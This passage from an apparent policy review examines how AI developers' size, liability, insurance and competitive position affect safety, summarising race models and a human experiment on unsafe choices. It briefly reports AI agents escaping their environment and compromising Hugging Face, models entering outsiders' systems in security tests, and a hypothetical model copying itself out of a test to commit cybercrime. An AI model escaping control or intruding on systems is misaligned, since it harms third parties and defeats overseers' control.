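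These studies suggest that a corporate group's total worth can be a poor measure of how careful its companies are. If SpaceX's AI business is a separate subsidiary, its incentive to be careful depends partly on whether victims could collect from SpaceX itself. Publishing a model's weights has an effect like selling an old well, because the people who then run the model may have no assets. Shavell proposes extending liability to parent companies and business partners that can control the risk. But wealthy partners may then refuse to deal with small developers, including careful ones.

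### When an AI developer has to pay

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI model generally has to rely on ordinary negligence or product-liability law. Product liability can apply even to a careful company if its product was defective, but courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, along with claims against Google. The ruling could extend liability from a start-up to a company with far more money, as Shavell had in mind. The companies later settled, so the case produced no verdict.

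The European Union goes further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business shut down by a cyberattack would have to claim under another law.

Victims must also show that the model caused the harm. Suppose a criminal writes part of a virus with one company's model, finds a target with another's and learns the rest from a search engine. To win against the first company, the victim would normally have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without its model. The criminal may have deleted the records needed to show this. If the model had open weights, someone may have altered it after release, and the developer can blame the alteration. The European directive lets courts presume causation if technical complexity makes it excessively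 difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

A company has less incentive to be careful if victims would struggle to prove it responsible for a disaster, just as it does if it couldn't afford the damages. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, a company able to pay for a $1 billion disaster would expect to pay $100 million for it. Its incentive would be no stronger than that of a company worth $100 million whose responsibility victims could always prove. Even a wealthy developer can therefore have little to fear from the courts.

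The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would address part of this problem by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The rule would seem to cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers without being asked, and Anthropic's models have already entered outsiders' systems during security tests. It probably would not cover a break-in that a criminal told a model to carry out, because the user intended the harm. The rule would help victims most where the developer can pay, since it would not by itself let them recover $1 billion from a company worth $200 million.

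### What compulsory insurance would change

Shavell shows that companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily if they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. If the utility insured itself for the full $1 billion, four-fifths of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Lawmakers can require it to buy insurance, but the effect on safety depends on how well the insurer can observe the utility's precautions.

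A fair premium equals the expected harm, which is $20 million without the training and $10 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the staff are trained and set the premium accordingly, the utility saves $10 million on its premium by spending $5 million on training, so it trains them. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way. The utility is then fully covered and has no financial reason to train anyone, whereas without insurance it had $200 million at risk. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful. It still discourages projects that aren't worth their risk, because the owner pays for the expected harm in advance.

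Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement can shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile. The asset rule can exclude even those that could afford insurance. In an example from Shavell's earlier paper, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but accidents are so rare that the expected harm is only $100,000. An owner who could easily afford a premium of that size might not have millions in assets. In AI, an asset rule would favour incumbents whether or not they were careful.

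Insurance cover makes customers less careful, so Trout asks when insurers still reduce harm overall. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect customers' practices and refuse to cover the worst. Some also pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

Trout argues that insurers do the least to improve safety when the victims are customers, because customers already have some power to punish a company for a dangerous product. Insurers can do the most to prevent rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, such as a model copying itself out of a test and committing major cybercrimes. Trout thinks companies take too little care to prevent these catastrophes for several reasons besides limited assets, including the race for market share and overconfident founders.

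Ordinary insurance typically excludes such catastrophes, and some insurers are retreating from AI risks more generally. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, which its customers own together. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents and have a reason to watch them. Trout would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the single company they cover, because the company would be insuring itself.

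Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The proposal also has serious critics. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, have collected cases in which insurers failed to control their customers' carelessness, charged too little to win business, or encouraged box-ticking. A mutual with no competitors would not need to underprice, but it could still charge the wrong price, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Trout also lists the danger that an insurance mandate would crowd out direct safety rules. Insurance doesn't cover deliberate attacks by the customer, and a mutual that owed $10 trillion would be as unable to pay as its members.

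The premium would also take a larger share of small developers' revenue. Suppose two companies each have a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of insured harm, and each pays a fair premium of $100 million. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but more than 10% of revenue at any developer that earns less than $1 billion. Some small developers would probably leave the market, as small drillers did in Texas. Their departure would reduce risk if insurers could identify careless developers and charge them more. If insurers couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones and charged both the same, the mandate would push out developers with low revenue, however careful they were.

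## Do companies take more risk when they fall behind?

A company's position in the race affects what it could gain, while reputation, lawsuits and insurance affect what it could lose. A company of any size can be ahead or behind. Several economic models connect a company's position to the risks it takes, but they differ on whether the danger comes mainly from the company that is behind or from the leader.

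### Why a company that is behind may gamble

Suppose two developers are each preparing a new model, and every customer will buy the better one. The leader's model will score 80 for quality and the laggard's will score 70. If the laggard switches to an unproven training method that is equally likely to produce a score of 90 or 50, its average score stays at 70, but its chance of winning rises from zero to one half. If the laggard keeps its usual method, the leader has no reason to try one that is equally likely to score 100 or 60, because it would give up a certain win for an even chance.

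Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, set out conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one throughout a long race. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, showed that this result doesn't require a single prize at the end. In their model, each player earns income continuously, and earns more the further ahead it is. Patient players still gamble when they are far enough behind, because income has a floor and they have little left to lose. If income rose in proportion to quality, without limit, the gamble in the example would gain the laggard nothing.

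"Risk" in these two papers means uncertainty about progress. A laggard that bets on an unproven training method mainly endangers its own budget. The argument that laggards take more risk applies to safety only if the company gambles by skipping tests or safeguards to save time. Even then the argument is weaker, because a large enough disaster would hurt the laggard too.

### A leader with a rival close behind

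In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which precautions slow teams down and a disaster ruins everyone. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

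A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays behind if

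s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.3, so the second team would overtake. The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads.

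| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

In this version of the model, the leader always wins, so all the danger comes from the leader cutting its precautions because a rival is close. More teams make the race more dangerous, since the top two are then likely to be closer together. The second team chooses an even lower safety level, 0.2 in the worked example, but this adds no danger because that team never finishes. Real companies that are behind still release AI systems, so their lower safety would matter more than it does in the model.

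If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.4. The stronger team still wins, so the race is most dangerous when every team is weak.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

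### Laggards close enough to win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. The weaker state can win. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance over time, and in each period the state can wait or deploy. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both sides. If it waits, it may learn to deploy the technology safely, or it may lose the race first.

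A stripped-down version with a single decision shows when a laggard will take the risk. Suppose the leader will win safely if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the leader wins as before. Count the cost of a disaster as 1 and the cost of losing as e, which is less than 1. Deploying then pays if

e > d / (w + d)

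With a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the laggard deploys if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 1%, it deploys only if e is above 0.91, so losing must be almost as bad as the disaster.

A laggard cuts corners only if it has a fair chance of winning and badly wants to avoid losing. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, one level with the leader can win without cheating, and one in between has a chance only by cutting a corner. In their full model, the risk of disaster falls if a laggard that would cut corners catches up, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. If the laggard is weak or only moderately averse to losing, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

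The leader may respond to a dangerous laggard by taking more risk, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. A modest improvement in safety can also increase the total danger. In one numerical example with enmity of 0.3, the laggard is willing to stay out if a full-strength deployment carries more than about a 17% risk of disaster, but below that level both states deploy at full strength.

The model can be adapted to companies by measuring both losses in money. A disaster can't cost a company's owners more than the company is worth, so e becomes the share of its value that the company would lose if beaten. Suppose a start-up worth $20 billion would lose $18 billion if beaten, and a company worth $2 trillion would lose $200 billion. Then e is 0.9 for the start-up and 0.1 for the large company. If deploying early carries a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the company, the start-up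 deploys if its chance of winning is above about 1%, while the large company would need a chance above 90%.

In this example, a small company with a single product is therefore more dangerous when it falls behind, because its whole value depends on the race. A very large company's value can depend on the race too. OpenAI's valuation rests mostly on future models, so falling permanently behind could destroy much of it.

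### Leaders that pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company developing at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays level with safety research. Once it gets ahead, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

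Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, which they call racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always develop at full speed. In pacing, the company behind still develops at full speed, but the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with safety research, both advance only as fast as safety research does.

Which pattern can last depends on how the danger compares with the profit from racing. Suppose a year of full-speed development adds about 20% to a company's own profit and takes about 10% off its rival's, and safety research moves at half of full speed. A company that races instead of pacing then makes an extra half-year of progress every year, which adds 10% to its own profit and takes 5% off its rival's. If both race, each gains about 5% a year. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever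 the leader is ahead of safety research, the model gives these results:

| Yearly risk of disaster | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both companies would prefer pacing, but a company that slows down alone gives up the full 10%, so neither wants to go first. In a numerical example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down, at least briefly, even if its rival keeps racing, unless it is already so far ahead of safety research that waiting would take too long. In that case, it keeps racing.

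In this model, the company that is behind can race without adding any danger, because the risk depends only on the most capable AI system in existence. This seems to understate the risk from laggards, because it assumes that both companies benefit equally from safety research. A real laggard may spend little on safeguards or publish its system's weights, so its system could be dangerous at a level of capability that the leader had already handled safely.

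The companies must also be able to see each other slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops can't start again. When the danger is high enough, each company prefers to stop only if its rival does too. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said roughly the same of their own companies in January 2026. In the model, the race ends at a predictable point if each company immediately sees the other stop, but if they take too long to find out, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

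Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it, which causes a similar delay. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company can use that time to race in secret. If companies doing safety research develop at half of full speed, six months of secret racing gives a company a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to internal models could shorten the delay.

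This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterwards, so a leader can only use information about a rival's capability to work out how much safety it must give up. Frontier developers release AI systems several times a year and can adjust to each other, so the newer race models are more realistic in this respect.

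### A race between 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

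In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. The table shows what different ways of playing would earn on average in a nine-round race, and how often players actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

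| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always choose Safe | 59 points each | 59 points each | 59 points each |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 points each | 27 points each | 7 points each |
| One Unsafe choice against a player who is always Safe | 109 points | 103 points | 99 points |
| Actual share of Unsafe choices | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

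One Unsafe choice is enough to beat a player who always chooses Safe, and it is worth making at every level of risk. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe at higher levels of risk, they are much worse off than if both had always chosen Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum. Players who took bigger gambles in a separate task weren't more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and that group chose Unsafe more often than the other two.

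The findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, an opponent's Unsafe choice would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The paper's evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (−0.238, p = 0.113).

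In these estimates, however, players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. Winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers overall, but this is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe is what puts a player ahead. In the type of statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's last choice (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) both narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

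To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%, while starting with Safe and then copying the opponent did best when it was 90%. The simulation matched the real players most closely when the simulated players often chose at random, so it only weakly supports the idea that people follow these strategies.

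The experiment is weak evidence about companies because its players were individuals competing for a few pounds, while a developer's decisions pass through managers, investors and lawyers. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, not rivals or outsiders. Players who finished behind couldn't suffer a setback at all, whereas a company that is behind can cause a disaster without winning anything. The most useful finding is probably that people respond to a rival's risky choice by taking risks themselves. If managers do the same, a careless developer could make its rivals less careful, whether that developer is ahead or behind.

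### Are small developers the ones behind?

Larger companies have repeatedly trailed smaller ones in the history of frontier AI. The table classifies each company by its size and position at the date shown.

| | Ahead | Behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | Anthropic, December 2026 | Google, January 2023 |
| Entrant | OpenAI, November 2022 | Z.ai, 2026 |

In 2022, OpenAI was ahead only among released chatbots. It has since become a large company (the top row) and, after its disappointing release in the autumn of 2026, has probably fallen behind (the right-hand column), which gives it a strong reason to catch up.

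Small developers are now nearly always behind, because few can afford the largest training runs. Z.ai's open model is about half a year behind in cyber skills, and the other developers with revenue under $1 billion are probably behind too. A difference between the safety records of small and large developers could therefore be due to size or to being behind.

The models also give different predictions for a company in Z.ai's position. Anderson and Cabral's result suggests that it will gamble. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard with almost no chance of winning doesn't cut corners. Z.ai may not need to win, since it can sell cheaper AI models to customers who don't need the best one. Anthropic and OpenAI each earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so coming second in this market still pays well. The pressure on laggards would be much greater if the first company to build some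 future system gained a lasting advantage, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Following a single company as its rank changes helps separate the effect of position from that of size. Google planned to accept more risk soon after ChatGPT put it behind in public chatbots, when its size had barely changed. This fits the view that falling behind makes a company less careful. But Google had also learned from ChatGPT's release that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, which would have been a reason to release one even without a rival ahead of it.

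## Does a larger number of competitors make the race less safe?

A new competitor can affect safety through its own conduct and through its effect on other companies. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, for example, put a new product on the market and also prompted Google to accept more risk. If three companies each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, a fourth that is equally careful raises the combined yearly risk from about 3% to about 4%. If its arrival also raises the other three companies' risk to 1.2% each, the total is about 4.5%. Economists disagree about whether a newcomer makes its rivals more or less careful, and most of their models treat all companies as the same size.

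### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". Doom hurts every company, whichever one causes it. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

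A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows why. N companies have equal resources. Each company's chance of winning is its share of everything the companies spend on speed. The chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its own resources that it spends on speed. The winner gains $100 billion if its AGI is safe, and every company loses $100 billion if it isn't. No company can do better by changing its own spending when each spends this fraction on speed:

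m / (m + 2), where m = (N − 1) / N

Here m is the share of the race's total speed held by a company's rivals. A company that speeds up gains only by reducing its rivals' chance of winning. Rivals hold half of the total chance when there are two companies and nine-tenths when there are ten.

| Companies | Spending on speed, and chance of disaster | Each company's expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
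| 2 | 20% | +$20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $0 |
| 4 | 27% | −$9 billion |
| 10 | 31% | −$24 billion |

With four companies, each expects to lose $9 billion but stays in the race because it would expect to lose $25 billion if it quit. The other three would still carry a 25% risk of disaster, and it could no longer win the prize. Dziuda explains the full model the same way in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

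Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of companies above which companies expect to lose from AGI but race anyway. When there are fewer companies than this, they expect to gain. The critical market size in the simple race is three companies.

### Racing toward an expected loss

Tan finds that even two companies can end up in a race that gives both an expected loss. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster whichever company releases it. The company that releases first gains $100 billion if the system is safe, and a disaster costs each company $1 trillion. A company that releases first has an expected loss of $230 billion, while one that lets its rival release first has an expected loss of $300 billion. Releasing first would still be better by $70 billion if the disaster cost each company $10 trillion, because a company faces the same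 expected loss from a disaster either way.

Tan calls the conditions in which companies release despite an expected loss the "suicide region". This region widens as the disaster gets worse, because the expected loss grows while the reason to go first stays the same. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race as long as the winner takes everything.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a company's restraint doesn't reduce the danger. If restraint did reduce it, a worse disaster would be a stronger reason to wait. The company in the example would wait if doing so cut the chance of disaster by more than 7 percentage points, or by more than 0.7 points for a $10 trillion disaster. Tan also assumes that the second company gets almost nothing, which is far from true in today's AI market.

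OpenAI's conduct in late summer 2026 partly fits these models. In August, its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI still released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The pause, though only partial, counts against Tan's prediction about smaller disasters.

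### When more resources make companies safer

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely below the critical market size and more likely above it. One possible explanation is that companies that expect to gain from AGI have less need to hurry when extra resources are already bringing it closer, so they can spend more on safety. For companies that expect to lose from AGI, the extra resources bring the loss closer, which makes the prize for finishing first more important.

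Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a different condition, which depends on technology. In their model, a more capable AI system is usually harder to make safe. If a company doubles its computing power for both safety and performance, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster change by a factor of

2^(a − tb)

where a and b measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, and t measures how much harder better performance makes safety. With a and b both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if t is 0.5 and worsen by 29% if t is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical companies safer only if safety improves fast enough to keep up with performance.

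Jensen and colleagues also find that a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving a single company a large enough subsidy. The company gets so far ahead that it can win the race and still pay for a high level of safety. The government would be deliberately making one developer dominant.

Smaller or badly aimed subsidies can backfire. When safety measures greatly reduce performance, helping a less productive company catch up makes the race closer, and both companies put less effort into safety. Subsidising a company that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals also often makes a disaster more likely. The model leaves out entry and exit, so it doesn't show whether a subsidy would drive other companies out or attract new ones.

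### Why more rivals might make companies more careful

A year before the joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite result about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models companies that choose how tightly to restrict their AI systems. Looser restrictions make a system more powerful, but restrictions that are too loose cause a disaster for everyone, and nobody knows in advance where the limit is. The danger therefore depends on the least restricted system. In any stable outcome, all the companies choose the same restrictions, and the company most eager to win determines how loose they are.

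In Polborn's worked example, the chance of disaster is

1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + v/N) / (kv)])

where N is the number of companies and v is the value of winning divided by the loss from a disaster. The number k measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful system. If a system is 10% more powerful than its only rival, it wins 57% of the time when k is 3 and 95% of the time when k is 30. The table uses a v of 0.1, so a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good.

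| Companies | Chance of disaster, k = 3 | Chance of disaster, k = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

These are the safest stable outcomes. Complete recklessness by everyone is also stable, because a company that tightens its restrictions alone loses power without making anyone safer.

Polborn's results differ from those of the simple race because the two models differ on which systems can cause a disaster. In the simple race, only the winner's AGI can cause one, so a company with little chance of winning has little to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a company that loosens its restrictions endangers itself even if it finishes last. With many rivals, it also gains less from loosening them, because a little extra power is less likely to make it the winner. Polborn's model seems more realistic if any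 advanced system could escape control, including one that a company uses only internally.

The harm from a reckless newcomer can outweigh this benefit. Suppose two companies have a v of 0.1 and a third enters with a v of 0.3. With k at 3, the chance of disaster rises from 6.7% to 15.4%, because the newcomer now sets the pace for all three. A start-up with little to lose and a large prize to win could have a high v for the same reasons that make companies judgment-proof.

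*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both effects of entry. If the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many companies share it, each company races harder as their number grows. If each newcomer adds its own danger, companies may put a smaller share of their computing power into research, as Polborn's result would suggest. But in Gan's numerical cases, total risk still rises, because the newcomer adds more danger than the extra caution removes.

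Gan's figures come largely from a published scenario about very advanced AI and aren't estimates of real risk. In the main case, three racing companies take 18 months to go from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 4%. This difference between racing and coordinating is much larger than the effect of adding or removing a rival anywhere in Polborn's table.

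### Releasing now or testing first

Choi and colleagues extend their model of a single company to two identical competitors. Each can release its AI system immediately or spend a period testing it. The two systems tend to have the same faults because developers use similar methods. If one company releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival releases its own.

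Suppose the market is worth $1 billion a period and each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe system costs a company that releases it alone $10 billion. Releasing without testing then loses $100 million on average in the first period:

90% × $1 billion − 10% × $10 billion = −$100 million

If tests catch every fault, the two companies would earn the most combined if both tested. But a company that goes first gains customers in the second period. With a correlation of 0.5 between the risks, both systems have an 85.5% chance of being safe together, so the gain from going first is $855 million multiplied by the amount by which the first company's market share exceeds one half.

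| Market share the first company keeps | Gain from going first | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | $43 million | Both test |
| 60% | $86 million | Both test, or both release |
| 70% | $171 million | Both release |

At 70%, the gain exceeds the $100 million loss, so each company releases regardless of what its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Both end up $50 million worse off than if they had both tested. At 60%, a company would test if it expected its rival to test, but it would release if it expected its rival to release, because the two would then share the market and each would lose only $50 million in the first period. Choi and colleagues attribute this second race to the fear of missing out.

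Racing is more attractive when companies' systems are similar. If each of two systems has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 81% if their risks are independent and 90% if they share every fault. With shared faults, a company that goes first is more likely to face a safe rival later, so its head start is worth more.

Liability solves only part of this problem. If each company pays the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit, the companies' joint interest matches society's, but each may still gain by releasing first. In the 70% case, raising the cost of an unsafe release from $10 billion to $12.5 billion would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. With less reliable tests, that much liability could also keep useful products off the market.

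Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for example through public support for open-weight models. However, nobody can recall published weights if they prove dangerous. They favour direct regulation based on risk where such policies are too weak.

Competition can also discourage early releases. If the two systems share every fault and tests are weak, each company may prefer to let the other release first and learn from the result. Both may then wait, even though an early release would raise their combined profits. But when the possible harm is large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither company releases early.

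The model compares two rivals with two companies that coordinate, so it can't show what effect a third company would have. It also leaves out spending on safety and differences in the companies' size or in how much they have to lose.

### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can increase spending on safety when customers suffer from a product's faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

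The developer may still spend too little on safety, because its fees capture only part of what safer models are worth to the agencies. In this economic model, the developer's customers compete with each other, so it doesn't show that more frontier developers would mean safer AI models. Tsoy also limits the analysis to everyday errors, which customers notice far more easily than catastrophic risks.

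### Small newcomers, cautious newcomers and mergers

In the simple race between AGI developers, the kind of newcomer also matters. The table starts with two large companies and adds a third.

| Newcomer | Newcomer's spending on speed | Large companies' spending on speed | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 20% | 20% |
| Equally large | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A tenth of the size | 29% | 21% | 22% |
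| Equally large, committed to 10% on speed | 10% | 22% | 20% |

The small newcomer is the least careful because its rivals have almost all the chance of winning, so it has the most to gain from speeding up. But it wins only about 6% of the time. Its entry raises the chance of disaster by 1.7 percentage points, and about 1.2 of those come from the large companies racing harder. This assumes that a disaster would cost the small company $100 billion, as it would the others. If the small company were worth less than that, it would be more reckless.

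The cautious newcomer leaves the chance of disaster almost unchanged, because its rivals hurry slightly more but it sometimes wins the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a cautious public project, which in their model can also make private companies more careful.

An existing company can slow its rival by committing to caution. If one of the two original companies limits its spending on speed to 10%, the other cuts its own to about 15%, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed company's expected result rises from $20 billion to $22 billion, and its rival's to $38 billion. The committed company would then gain more by raising its spending back to about 18%, so the commitment must be hard to break. In Gan's model, too, rivals slow only part of the way when one company holds back.

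Mergers are another possible safety policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some conditions, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Going from three companies to two cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to 20% in the simple race, but raises it from 6.1% to 6.7% in Polborn's example. A single developer is safest in both, but it would have great market power, and a fault in its model could affect every business that relied on it. A merger has these effects only if it removes an independent developer. SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave xAI a richer owner but left the number of frontier developers the same.

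Companies could cooperate without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research, though competition law may discourage rivals from working together. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's main case, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would cut the chance of disaster only from 75% to 54% if the companies kept racing.

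## What do other hazardous industries show about company size and accidents?

The race models rely largely on invented numbers because frontier AI has had few serious accidents. Researchers have used the thousands of accidents in older industries to compare large companies with small ones. Almost every study measures size differently, using flights for airlines, revenue for drug companies, staff for factories and assets for banks.

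### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied whether 35 large American airlines had more accidents after a financially bad year between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured financial health by the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Because a crash costs money, using the same year's margin could make the resulting loss look like a cause of the crash.

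An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's margin was associated with a 7.4% fall in its accident rate, for example from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate was only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That counts against the explanation that some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

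Size had no clear effect of its own, but profits seemed to matter more at smaller airlines. The table shows what Rose's estimates imply for an airline whose margin rises by five percentage points. An incident is a hazardous event that causes no death, serious injury or substantial damage.

| Airline size | Change in accidents, 1957–86 | Change in incidents, 1981–86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | −13% | −19% |
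| Medium | −9% | −13% |
| Large | −3% (could be zero) | +4% |

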